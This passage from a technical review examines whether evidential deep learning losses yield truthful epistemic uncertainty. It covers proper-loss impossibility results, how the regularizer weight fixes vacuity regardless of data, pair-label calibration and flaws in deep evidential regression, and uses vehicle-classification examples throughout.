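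Even a unique best report would not fix this. For counts, such as the number of vehicles in a convoy, the usual second-order distribution is the Gamma distribution. The theorem shows that each Gamma distribution yields a different prediction for the count, so the ties disappear. But minimizing the loss then yields the spread that makes the predicted counts fit best, which need not match the reference distribution, the variation one would see from retraining on fresh data.

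### Forty runs on the same data

The theorems apply to perfect minimisation, which an optimizer might not reach. Jürgens and colleagues tested this on the simulated problem they used to approximate the reference distribution. Its single input feature ranged from 0 to 1, but the training data covered only the lower half. The evidential network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and output the two parameters of a Beta distribution.

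When the average was taken outside the loss and no regularizer was used, the reported distribution was close to a point mass after 5,000 epochs. The 95% band around the mean prediction was narrow whether training used 100, 500 or 1,000 points, while the reference distribution was clearly wider.

They then trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points for up to 15,000 epochs, varying only the random starting weights. With the average outside, the Beta parameters were still growing when training ended. This fits the arithmetic above, in which more evidence always lowers the loss, but by less and less. Such a network's uncertainty estimate therefore depends partly on when its developers stop training.

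When the average was taken inside the loss, the parameters differed widely between networks trained on the same data. If two equally accurate vehicle classifiers differed in this way, a rule that refers every image with vacuity above 0.4 to a human could refer far more images from one than from the other.

The experiment is useful because ordinary training did what the theorems predict on a problem simple enough for the right answer to be known. It is too small to show how large either effect would be in an image classifier with millions of weights.

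### Why no loss on single labels can be strictly proper

A cleverer loss might seem to be the remedy. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss that compares a second-order report with one label could reward honesty. Suppose a learner believes Q and reports Q̂. Its expected loss is

$$S_2(\hat Q, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, L_2(\hat Q, k)\Big] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k\, L_2(\hat Q, k)$$

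The first expression is the paper's definition, written out for K classes. The second follows because L₂(Q̂, k) does not depend on p, so the averaging affects only p_k. The formula therefore depends on the learner's belief only through its mean p̄.

One person is certain that a coin is fair, while another has no idea of its bias and considers every value equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. With squared error averaged over the reported distribution Q, reporting that the coin is certainly fair has an expected loss of 0.50, and reporting a flat distribution has an expected loss of 0.67. The second person therefore does better by claiming a certainty they do not have. If some other loss favoured the flat report, the first person would do better by hiding what they know.

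A strictly proper loss would make each person's own belief their single best report. No loss can do this for both people, because they have different beliefs but identical expected losses for any report. This argument needs only the first premise, that the loss is computed from one label at a time, and doesn't depend on convexity or the Dirichlet distribution. Adding a regularizer doesn't help, because a regularized loss is still a function of the report and one label.

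The paper's own theorems are meant to establish a stronger conclusion, that no reasonable loss is even proper. A loss is proper if no report does better than the honest one, though others may do equally well. Under the classification theorem in the January 2023 version, a loss that meets either of two conditions cannot be proper.

- The loss changes almost continuously with the report, and one report has a lower loss than another on a given label exactly when its mean gives that label a higher probability.
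- For some label, one report has a lower loss than another even though its mean gives that label a lower probability. In addition, the summed differences between its losses on the other labels and its loss on this one are no larger than the other report's.

The first condition is meant to describe losses that favour narrow distributions, and the second, losses whose regularizer favours flat ones. The paper acknowledges that the two conditions do not cover every loss.

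As stated, though, neither condition rules out a proper loss. With two classes, the loss (1 − m)² meets the first condition, where m is the mean probability that the report gives to the observed label. If a learner's mean probability of heads is q, reporting a mean of r has an expected loss of q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which is lowest when r equals q. No report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, so the loss is proper. With three classes, the squared error of the mean prediction meets the second condition and is also proper.

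Neither counterexample helps an evidential network, because both losses reward the correct mean and ignore the spread, as cross-entropy does when the average is inside the logarithm. The counterexamples don't refute the result that no *strictly* proper loss exists. That result matters here because a loss that gives different spreads the same score doesn't train the network to report the right one. The paper's conclusion is also limited to strictly proper losses.

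### Matching a target from elsewhere

Shen and colleagues reply that the 2023 result applies to one form of objective. If another procedure can supply a target distribution Q\*, a network can learn to match it by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q\* to its own output. This objective rewards the correct spread as well as the correct mean. Distillation works this way by training one network to reproduce the varied predictions of many, so each image comes with a collection of probability vectors instead of a single label.

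The reply is sound for distillation, but whether the network's uncertainty is accurate then depends on the target. A network that perfectly matches an overconfident ensemble will be overconfident too.

Shen and colleagues also apply the reply to standard evidential losses, because many of these can be rewritten as a divergence from a target. The reply is less convincing here because the target comes from the observed label and constants that the designer chooses. The loss is therefore still a function of the report and one label, and its expected value still depends on the learner's belief only through the mean. Shen and colleagues concede that such a target may not be meaningful.

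Shen and colleagues found errors in the 2022 paper's proofs of two theorems about regularized losses. But for the case without a regularizer, they reach the same result as the paper's first theorem by a different route. As λ goes to zero, the best distribution under their formula narrows to a single point.

### Several labels for the same input

The first premise can also fail, if the training data contain more than one label for each input, as in the X-ray example of Ahdritz and colleagues. Suppose two labels are independent draws from the same true class probabilities p. The probability that a learner assigns to seeing class i and then class j is the average of p_i p_j over its belief, and this average depends on the spread of the belief as well as its mean. For two tosses of one coin:

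| Belief about the coin | Heads on one toss | Two heads | Two tails | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Any bias equally likely | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The variance of the belief is the probability of heads on both of two tosses minus the square of the probability of heads on one toss. For the middle row, that gives 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, the variance of a flat distribution.

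In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method. Their model predicts the first label of a pair, then is given that label and predicts the second. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which doesn't help a student who already knows the subject. Likewise, a model that has learned the true class probabilities gains nothing from the first label, because the two labels are independent given those probabilities. If the first label changes the model's prediction of the second, the model had not learned the true probabilities.

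The size of the change measures epistemic uncertainty. For a label y and an input x, it is

$$\hat V(y \mid x) = \hat p(y \mid x)\,\big[\hat p(y \mid y, x) - \hat p(y \mid x)\big]$$

where p̂(y | y, x) is the predicted probability that the second label is y, given that the first was. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair predicts heads at one half before and after seeing one head, so V̂ is zero. Someone who considers every bias equally likely moves from one half to two thirds, and V̂ is ½ × (⅔ − ½) = 1/12, matching the table. No real label is necessary once training is over, because the model can condition on its own guess.

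Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, so that pairs it gives a 20% chance occur 20% of the time, then its mean and covariance equal the true mean and covariance of the class probabilities among inputs it cannot tell apart. They call this property second-order calibration. The proof makes no assumption about how the class probabilities vary with the input. However, training with cross-entropy encourages calibrated predictions of pairs but does not ensure them.

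They compared several methods on a simulated problem in which the class probabilities varied both slowly and rapidly. With a large training set, an ensemble smoothed over the rapid variation and reported low uncertainty where it was wrong. The 2018 evidential classifier, with its regularizer, reported high uncertainty in a region where it fitted well. The pair method's uncertainty matched the actual squared error in both kinds of region. It also did better than various existing methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that many people had labelled. Only the image classifier's data format and output layer had to change.

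Pairs of labels reveal only the mean and covariance of a belief, and more labels reveal more of its shape. Ahdritz and colleagues show that with k labels per input, a predictor can estimate the first k moments of the distribution of true class probabilities within a group of inputs (the first moment is the mean, and the second then gives the variance). The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels are enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty if both are measured by squared error instead of entropy. Two could also be enough for an evidential network, because once the mean of a Dirichlet distribution is known, a single variance determines its total S, the only remaining unknown.

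Ahdritz and colleagues also give a way to add this to a classifier after training. The method groups inputs that receive the same prediction and estimates the mixture of class probabilities in each group from inputs that each have k labels. The number of such inputs it needs grows with the number of classes raised to the power k. With ten classes, that factor is 100 for two labels per input and 10,000 for four, so large values of k are realistic mainly when another model can produce the labels on demand.

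The guarantees hold on average over inputs from the same source as the training data. Training a classifier on pairs of labels for vehicle images would not make its uncertainty about a boat trustworthy.

The labels also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange for military targets. Suppose a ground team confirms what an image shows, and the data set records that finding twice. The two labels will always agree, even if the image is so blurred that it could show either a truck or a tank. This is the pattern in the last row of the coin table. A network trained on such pairs would treat every ambiguous image as if it had a definite answer the network had not yet learned, and would report aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic. Two analysts who learned from the same recognition guide would cause a milder version of this error, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

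## How the regularizer sets the amount of uncertainty

Without a regularizer, the usual losses are lowest when an evidential network's epistemic uncertainty is zero. Any uncertainty left after training comes from the regularizer, whose weight λ the designer chooses, or from stopping training early. Shen and colleagues found that for a large group of evidential losses, the uncertainty on familiar inputs, measured as vacuity, depends only on λ and the number of classes, not on the amount of data.

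### The distribution that λ selects

Their Theorem 5.1 covers losses with two parts: an ordinary loss averaged over the reported distribution Q, and λ times the KL divergence from Q to a fixed prior, which is usually flat. Take cross-entropy as the ordinary loss, and consider images of one kind, with true class probabilities η₁ to η_K. Averaged over the labels such images receive, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\Big[-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \ln p_k\Big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big[Q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\big]$$

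The flat distribution has the same density everywhere, so the divergence is the average of ln Q(p) plus a constant. Putting both parts under one average gives

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\Big[\ln Q(p) - \ln \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\eta_k/\lambda}\Big] + \text{constant}$$

Apart from a constant factor, the product is the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + η_k/λ. The loss is therefore λ times the divergence from Q to that Dirichlet, plus a constant. A divergence is lowest when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal output is

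$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}, \qquad S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

1/λ acts as a number of imaginary labels. When λ is 0.01, the ideal network's stated uncertainty is what it would be if there were exactly 100 labels for this kind of image, whether the training set contained 5 or 50,000.

In the coin example from the earlier sections, setting λ to 0.1 gives Beta(8, 4) for seven heads in ten tosses, which is exactly the Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior. The same λ also gives Beta(8, 4) for 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, where the posterior is Beta(7001, 3001). Setting λ to 0.0001 gives Beta(7001, 3001) in both cases, which is right for the large sample but far too certain for the small one.

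The table applies the formula to ten classes. The last two columns describe an image that certainly shows a truck, so the correct probability for truck is 1 and the correct aleatoric uncertainty is 0. The aleatoric score is the average entropy of the first-order distributions drawn from the Dirichlet, and its maximum is 2.30.

| λ | Sum of parameters S | Vacuity | Probability of truck | Aleatoric score |
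|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.091 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.0099 | 0.991 | 0.067 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.0010 | 0.999 | 0.009 |

λ therefore distorts the aleatoric score as well as the epistemic one. At λ = 1 the network still ranks truck first, so its accuracy need not suffer, but it gives truck a probability of only 18%.

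The vacuity formula has no term for the image, so an ideal network would produce the same vacuity for a truck model with ten thousand training pictures as for one with five. Any difference in vacuity between two familiar images therefore comes from the network's failure to reach that ideal.

The theorem covers several methods that were derived separately. Shen and colleagues prove that belief matching, posterior networks and a later version of prior networks all minimise the same kind of divergence on familiar inputs. The designer's choice is explicit in prior networks, because their target adds a fixed number, typically 100 or 1,000, to the correct class's parameter, which corresponds to a λ of 0.01 or 0.001.

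The result assumes that the network is flexible enough to output the ideal distribution for every input and that training reaches the minimum. A posterior network may not be flexible enough, because it has to build its evidence from a density estimate. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data, unless the loss explicitly includes such inputs.

### More data, the same uncertainty

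Shen and colleagues checked the prediction by training evidential methods on samples of different sizes. They measured accuracy and average mutual information, their epistemic score, on a held-out test set. Accuracy rose as the samples grew, while mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. The same happened with simulated two-dimensional data. When they varied λ instead, the aleatoric score changed even though the randomness in the data stayed the same.

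The theorem describes an ideal that real networks don't reach, so it took an experiment to show that the effect survives ordinary training. The experiment does not show that the remaining uncertainty is large. With ten classes and λ at 0.0001, the default in these experiments, the theoretical minimum vacuity is 0.001, which is too small to notice in use. The practical danger at that setting is too little uncertainty, because training would push a network toward the same near-certainty even with only a few dozen images per class.

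Ordinary Bayesian inference also requires choosing a prior, as defenders could point out, but that prior enters only once, and the data gradually outweigh it. In an evidential loss, as Bengs and colleagues point out, the penalty applies to every training example, so it grows in step with the data and keeps its influence. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives its loss from Bayesian principles but still multiplies the penalty by a constant β as well as the usual warm-up factor, so the designer still chooses the penalty's strength.

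Bengs and colleagues consider making λ shrink as the data set grows. For the coin, setting λ to 1/N makes the ideal output the exact posterior. They object that the uncertainty would still come from outside the learner. The approach is also harder to apply to images, because N should be the number of training images relevant to the one at hand. That number varies by image and is unknown, though posterior networks try to estimate it.

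Pandey and colleagues defend the original design on other grounds, describing high uncertainty away from the training data as an intentional effect of the prior and the penalty. This explains the designers' intent but does not address the theorem, which concerns familiar inputs. The penalty also applies only to training images.

### The uncertainty budget

Jürgens and colleagues reach a related conclusion without a formula for the ideal output. Instead of minimising "fit plus λ times penalty", they minimise the fit term alone while keeping the total penalty below a limit t. The two problems have the same solution when t equals the total penalty at the first problem's solution, so choosing λ amounts to choosing t. They describe this limit as a budget of epistemic uncertainty for the whole training set.

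The name is slightly misleading because the penalty measures distance from a flat distribution, so the limit caps total certainty and sets a minimum for total uncertainty. Since the loss on its own favours certainty, a network that averages outside the loss will normally reach the cap. Either way, the designer fixes a total before training, and the data only influence how the network divides it among the images.

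From this they derive Theorem 3.4: for any source of data, there is some λ and some input for which the network's output differs from the reference distribution, which is the spread of predictions from retraining on fresh data. Taken literally, this is a weak claim, because one bad λ is enough to make it true, and λ = 0 is already bad for losses that average outside. Shen and colleagues argue that their formula extends the claim to every λ. That is correct if an exact match is required, but the mismatch can be small. For ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the reference distribution has a standard deviation of 0.145, and the ideal output for seven heads at λ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.131. The mismatch becomes serious when the same λ is used for many inputs with different amounts of relevant data.

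Jürgens and colleagues tested this in a simulation that reused the one-feature problem from the experiment with forty runs. They trained networks with λ at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. At 100 evenly spaced inputs, they measured the Wasserstein distance between the network's output and the reference, which is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The distance stayed relatively high both inside and outside the training range, and changing λ by orders of magnitude had little effect on the pattern. At λ = 0.01, the uncertainty bands were wider than without a regularizer but still clearly wrong, especially where there were no data.

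The regularizer did make training more stable. It greatly slowed the growth of the Beta parameters when the average was outside the loss, and it made the forty networks differ far less from one another when the average was inside. In the second case, many Beta distributions with the same mean fit equally well, and even a tiny λ favours the flattest. For a mean of 0.7, that is roughly Beta(1.96, 0.84), with a standard deviation of 0.23. Repeated training runs then agree on the uncertainty, but it still doesn't depend on the number of tosses in the data.

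### Why the 2018 classifier behaves differently

The formula 1 + η_k/λ does not describe the original evidential classifier of Sensoy and colleagues, mainly because its penalty leaves out the evidence for the labelled class, whereas Shen and colleagues analyse a penalty on the whole distribution. The classifier also uses squared error, for which Shen and colleagues' theorem gives a target that is not a Dirichlet distribution.

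The penalty's original weight is 1 from the tenth epoch onwards. If the penalty covered the whole distribution at that weight, the loss for a perfectly clear image with ten classes would be lowest at a vacuity of about 0.99. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) notes that the actual penalty is zero for a correctly classified image with no evidence for other classes.

*Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) compared training with and without the penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the penalty pushed the total evidence for wrong classes almost to zero. The paper calls the penalty nonessential because it typically does little to improve uncertainty estimates. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) warns that the penalty can still change the overall scale of the evidence,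 and therefore the vacuity.

Suppose first that the labels are clean, so that every image of a certain kind is labeled "truck". The network can avoid the penalty by setting its tank evidence to zero. The remaining loss falls whenever truck evidence rises, whatever the value of λ, so nothing in the loss bounds the evidence. With ten classes, the loss is 0.0088 at a parameter sum of 110 and 0.0001 at a sum of 1,010. In practice, the evidence stops growing because training ends or because a separate limit restricts the size of the weights.

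Now suppose that images of another kind are truly ambiguous, and that half carry each label. Every truck label penalises the tank evidence, and every tank label penalises the truck evidence, so the penalty reaches both. With two classes and equal parameters a, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2(2a+1)} + \lambda\left(\ln a + \frac{1}{a} - 1\right)$$

As evidence grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises. They balance at a = 1.12 when λ is 1, at 2.8 when λ is 0.1, and close to 1/(4λ) when λ is small. So for ambiguous images, λ sets the amount of evidence much as it does in the theorem.

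Between these extremes, vacuity depends on how often the labels disagree. For two classes and λ at 1, the lowest-loss outputs are:

| Share of truck labels | Parameters (truck, tank) | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1.12, 1.12) | 0.89 |
| 90% | (5.4, 1) | 0.31 |
| 99% | (24.5, 1) | 0.08 |
| 100% | (no limit, 1) | approaches 0 |

The number of images doesn't affect any row. Vacuity would still be 0.89 after a million half-and-half images, even though that many labels would leave almost nothing more to learn about the probabilities. In this design, vacuity on familiar images mostly measures disagreement among the labels, which is aleatoric uncertainty.

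One attraction of the Dirichlet output is that it can, in principle, separate an unfamiliar image, with evidence of (0, 0, 0), from a familiar but ambiguous one, with evidence of (40, 40, 40). But the 2018 loss trains the network to give almost the same output for both. If the labels for an image are split evenly among three classes and λ is 1, the loss is lowest at evidence of about 0.08 for each class and a vacuity of 0.93.

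These figures assume that the network treats the ambiguous images alike. A large network may instead memorise each training image with its label. Every label then affects the loss as an unambiguous one would, so the evidence again has no limit. A real classifier will fall somewhere between these two cases, which makes its vacuity harder to predict than the theorem suggests.

*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) reviews three regularizers for evidential classifiers and finds that all three are meant to reduce evidence for wrong classes. It adds that they push images towards the region of zero evidence, where the network has trouble learning.

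### A mistake in two proofs

Bengs and colleagues published two theorems about λ in 2022, before the exact formula was known. The theorems concern that paper's two conditions, that uncertainty should fall as data accumulate and that the report should converge on the true probabilities. The report fails to converge if λ is too large (Theorem 2). If λ is too small, the best report is a point mass at every sample size, so uncertainty never falls (Theorem 3).

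Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the entropy of a point mass to be zero. For a continuous quantity such as a coin's probability of heads, the relevant entropy is differential entropy. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has a differential entropy of ln w, which is −2.3 for a width of 0.1 and −6.9 for 0.001. This falls without limit as the interval narrows, so the entropy of a point mass is minus infinity. With a flat prior, the penalty is λ times the negative of the distribution's differential entropy, plus a constant, so a point mass has an infinite penalty for any λ above zero.

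With the correction, a point mass is never the best report when λ is positive. This strengthens one theorem, because convergence then fails for every positive λ, not only for large ones. It also rules out the other, Theorem 3, which Shen and colleagues reject. Theorem 3 would fail even if entropy were measured on a grid, where a point mass does have an entropy of zero. Moving a tiny share of the probability to the next grid cell raises the entropy proportionally far more than it raises the loss, so the theorem would not hold for any positive λ.

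The conclusion that Bengs and colleagues wanted from Theorem 3 still holds, at least for cross-entropy, by an argument that neither paper gives. For a fair coin with λ at 0.1, the best report after one toss is Beta(11, 1) or Beta(1, 11), with a standard deviation of 0.077. After two tosses, half of all sequences contain one head and one tail, and the best report for those is Beta(6, 6), with a standard deviation of 0.139. The average standard deviation is then 0.108, and it keeps rising towards 0.139 as the tosses approach an even split. Uncertainty measured by standard deviation therefore grows with the data, which breaks the first condition. Vacuity stays the same after every toss.

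The error does not affect another illustration in their paper. A learner who knows for certain that a coin is fair would still minimise the loss at λ = 1 by reporting Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is nearly flat. Concentrating the report around one half would reduce the average prediction loss only slightly, because wrong guesses about a fair coin add little to it, and the penalty for concentration would outweigh that gain. Bengs and colleagues suggest reading such a report as "knowing the prediction does not matter".

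### A simulation that contradicts its own definition

Bengs and colleagues also ran the coin-toss simulation, which gave zero entropy at λ = 0, with positive values of λ. They measured entropy in bits with 1,000 bins, so a flat distribution has an entropy of 9.97 and a point mass has an entropy of 0. They interpret the results as confirming their theorems because, for large λ, the entropy is still well above zero after 100,000 tosses.

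The published entropies do not fit the loss the paper defines. The following check is a new calculation. With squared error on the probability of heads, the derivation behind Theorem 5.1 gives a bell curve centred on the observed fraction of heads and cut off at 0 and 1. If the penalty applies to every toss, as the paper's definitions and proofs specify, the variance before the cut-off is λ/2 at any sample size. For a fair coin, the entropy should then stay close to 9.7 bits for λ = 0.1 and 9.96 bits for λ = 1 in every column. If one penalty applies to the summed loss of all N tosses, the variance is λ/(2N), and the entropy should fall as N grows.

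| λ | Entropy for a fair coin | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Published | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | Calculated from λ/(2N) | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.21 | 1.55 |
| 1 | Published | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 1 | Calculated from λ/(2N) | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.21 |
| 10 | Published | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |
| 10 | Calculated from λ/(2N) | 9.71 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

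The match is close, and the largest gaps are in cells where the ten repeated runs also varied most. Even without the formula, one can see that multiplying the tosses by ten has nearly the same effect as dividing λ by ten. The appendix repeats the simulation with three classes, where the distribution can narrow in two directions, so each tenfold increase in data should lower the entropy by 3.32 bits. At λ = 10, the published entropy falls by 3.29 bits, from 6.91 to 3.62, between 1,000 and 10,000 observations.

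The row for λ = 0.00001 fits neither reading, because its published entropy is zero throughout. At ten tosses, the entropy should be about 1.5 bits if the penalty is applied once, since the ratio of λ to N is the same as for 100,000 tosses at λ = 0.1. If the penalty is applied to every toss, it should be 3.2 bits. The search may have failed to find the minimum in this row.

So the simulation most likely used a single penalty for the whole data set. If so, it shows a loss whose uncertainty shrinks steadily towards zero as data accumulate, as the two conditions require, and it can't support Theorem 2. The results with λ at zero are unaffected because they involve no penalty.

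The simulation does support another of the paper's criticisms. Bengs and colleagues found nearly the same entropies for a fair coin and for one with a 5% chance of heads. The entropies should differ, because the fraction of heads varies less from sample to sample when heads are rare. After 1,000 tosses, a Bayesian posterior would have a standard deviation of about 0.016 for the fair coin and 0.007 for the biased one. Even if the penalty applies only once, squared error needs a λ of 0.5 to match the first value and 0.095 to match the second, so choosing λ requires knowing the coin's bias.

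### The weights in use

There is no standard value of λ. Sensoy and colleagues let it rise to 1, Jürgens and colleagues used 0.01 for their main comparison, and Shen and colleagues used 0.0001 by default after finding that smaller values helped their networks detect unfamiliar images.

The regularizer's weight can change with the data set even within one benchmark. In the probly library, Hofman and colleagues train the 2018 classifier with a weight that rises to 1.0 over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and to 0.01 over 5 epochs on ImageNet. Their posterior network has a weight of 0.00001 on its entropy term.

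The theorem suggests why the weight λ might need to change between data sets. In the vacuity formula, λ matters only through its product with the number of classes. The weight is 1.0 for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 0.01 for ImageNet, which has 1,000, so the product is 10 and the vacuity is 0.91 in both cases. A weight of 1.0 on ImageNet would give a vacuity of 0.999. The formula is only a rough guide because the library trains this classifier with squared error. But it shows that a developer who adds vehicle types to a classifier without changing λ may raise the vacuity of every familiar image.

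Changing λ can have an even larger effect. If a ten-class network reached the theoretical ideal, a rule that refers every image with vacuity above 0.4 to a human would refer all familiar images at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 0.01.

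## Evidential regression and the reading of uncertainty from training speed

A drone or missile also has to estimate continuous quantities, such as the range to a vehicle or the depth of each pixel in an image. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) extended the evidential approach from classes to these quantities. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) showed in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that the loss cannot determine the two uncertainties the network outputs. They argue that the epistemic uncertainty mostly reflects how quickly the network learned during training.

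### Four outputs and two uncertainties

An ordinary regression network outputs one number, such as a range of 400 metres. A Gaussian network outputs a mean and a variance, so it can report noisy measurements but not doubt about its own mean. The evidential network treats the mean μ and the variance σ² as unknown and outputs a second-order distribution over both, called the normal-inverse-gamma distribution:

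$$\sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mu \mid \sigma^2 \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\gamma, \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right)$$

The network has one output for each of the four parameters. γ is the prediction, and β sets the scale of the noise. ν and α resemble the evidence in a classifier, because they stand for the number of imaginary measurements behind the mean and behind the variance. The two reported uncertainties, as variances, are

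$$\text{aleatoric: } \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic: } \mathrm{Var}[\mu] = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

Each training example supplies a single measured value y. To compare the four outputs with it, Amini and colleagues average over every mean and variance that the distribution covers. The result is a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It has its centre at γ, 2α degrees of freedom (the more there are, the lighter the tails), and a width w given by

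$$w^2 = \frac{\beta(1 + \nu)}{\nu\alpha}$$

The main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of this density at y. The regularizer cannot be the one from classification, because the divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. Amini and colleagues instead multiply the total evidence by the size of the error:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \mathrm{St}_{2\alpha}(y;\, \gamma, w^2) + \lambda\, |y - \gamma|\,(2\nu + \alpha)$$

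The penalty on evidence is zero when the prediction is exact and grows with the error. Evidence is counted as 2ν + α, but Meinert and colleagues note that the weights look swapped. The mean is estimated from ν imaginary measurements and the variance from 2α, so ν + 2α would be a better count.

The first results were strong. On nine small tabular data sets, the evidential network had the best negative log-likelihood or came within statistical error of it. Negative log-likelihood is the main part of the loss, computed here on test data, and lower is better. The network ran in about 1 millisecond, compared with about 3.5 for an ensemble of five. For depth estimation from single indoor photographs, it was better calibrated than an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout. Its uncertainty also rose on outdoor driving scenes, which were absent from its training data.

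### Three reports for one prediction

The Student-t distribution has three parameters (centre, width and degrees of freedom), but the network has four outputs, so many combinations of ν and β give the same predictive distribution. The same problem arises in classification when the average is taken inside the logarithm.

Suppose the network predicts a range of 400 metres with α = 2 and w = 3 metres, and the true range is 402 metres. The last two columns of the table give the two parts of the loss for λ = 0.01.

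| ν | β | Aleatoric standard deviation (m) | Epistemic standard deviation (m) | Likelihood part | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.36 | 4.05 | 1.28 | 2.34 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 9 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.28 | 4.05 | 2.34 | 0.044 |

The top row attributes most of the uncertainty to noisy measurements, and the bottom row attributes most of it to ignorance. No measured range could favour one row over the other, because all three rows assign identical probabilities to every possible range. A rule that hands control to a human when the epistemic standard deviation exceeds 2 metres would trigger on the second and third rows but not on the first.

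In every row, the two variances add up to 18, the variance of the predictive distribution. The likelihood determines this total but not how to divide it. The formulas give an epistemic share of 1/(1 + ν), so the division depends only on ν. Good negative log-likelihood scores, like those on the nine tabular data sets, therefore can't show that the division is right.

The regularizer breaks the tie by favouring the smallest ν whenever there is any error, and measurement noise ensures that there always is some. Meinert and colleagues show that the network can keep lowering the loss by sending ν towards zero and adjusting β to keep the width the same, whatever the data are. A perfectly trained regression network would reach that limit, where the epistemic share of the uncertainty is 100%, even after a million measurements. A classifier trained without a regularizer has the opposite problem, because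 its loss is lowest when it reports no epistemic uncertainty.

### How training speed becomes uncertainty

Meinert and colleagues repeated a test from the original paper. They drew 1,000 points from the curve y = x³ between −4 and 4, added noise with a standard deviation of 3, and trained a small network for 500 epochs with λ at 0.01. They did this with 50 random starts. As in the original paper, the epistemic estimate was large outside the training range, where it should be large.

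The aleatoric estimate should have been 3 everywhere, but it peaked at only about 0.7. The width w, however, came out close to 3, and α settled near 2. With those values, the formulas imply that ν was about 0.03 at the peak and that about 97% of the predicted variance there was epistemic, even though the peak was in the middle of a well-sampled range.

If the loss gives no guidance, the epistemic estimate should not look sensible anywhere. Meinert and colleagues explain its success by what happens to ν during training:

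1. Early errors are large. The penalty pushes ν down at a rate proportional to the error, so ν falls fastest where the network is slowest to fit the data. A smaller ν also widens the predictive distribution, which helps to cover large errors.
2. As the fit improves, the distribution needs to narrow. Narrowing favours a larger ν, which opposes the penalty, and the fall in ν slows down.
3. Once the width matches the noise, the penalty again lowers ν, with β changing to hold the width constant. The errors are now smaller, so this drift is slow, and training ends before ν reaches zero.

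The final ν therefore depends mainly on the errors in the first epochs, so slow learning serves as a proxy for missing knowledge. The interaction between ν and the width is essential. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to a loss in which ν had no other role, the optimizer quickly drove ν to zero, even with a very small λ.

Learning speed is a plausible substitute for epistemic uncertainty, since a network often learns slowly where examples are rare or the pattern is complicated. But learning speed also depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the starting weights. Starting from pretrained weights, as many teams do, would change the network's history of errors and probably ν, even if the final predictions were the same.

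The cubic curve may also make the method look better than it is. The curve reaches 64 at x = 4, so a network whose outputs start near zero makes its largest early errors at the ends of the training range, next to the regions without data. No errors outside the range push ν down, so the high uncertainty there is extrapolated, probably from those ends.

Meinert and colleagues suggest that learning speed might even avoid the limit proved by Bengs and colleagues, that minimising a loss cannot yield truthful epistemic uncertainty. Those proofs concern the minimum of the loss, while the history of training carries extra information. But nobody has shown that this information has the right magnitude, and Meinert and colleagues conclude that only relative changes in the score are meaningful.

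### Noise that passes for ignorance

If errors drive ν, noisy data should lower it even where examples are plentiful. Meinert and colleagues tested this with a curve that is zero except for a very narrow spike of height 1 at x = 0.5. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to the left of the spike and 0.1 to the right. Their small network could not fit the spike, so its epistemic uncertainty should have been high there and fallen equally on both sides. With the original loss, it was lopsided because the noise on the right affected it.

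Dividing the error in the penalty by the width w largely fixed this. An error of 0.1 then adds little to the penalty where errors of that size are normal. In the spike test, Meinert and colleagues combined this change with a Gaussian likelihood in place of the Student-t. The epistemic estimate became symmetric, but it varied more between random starts.

They also propose new measures:

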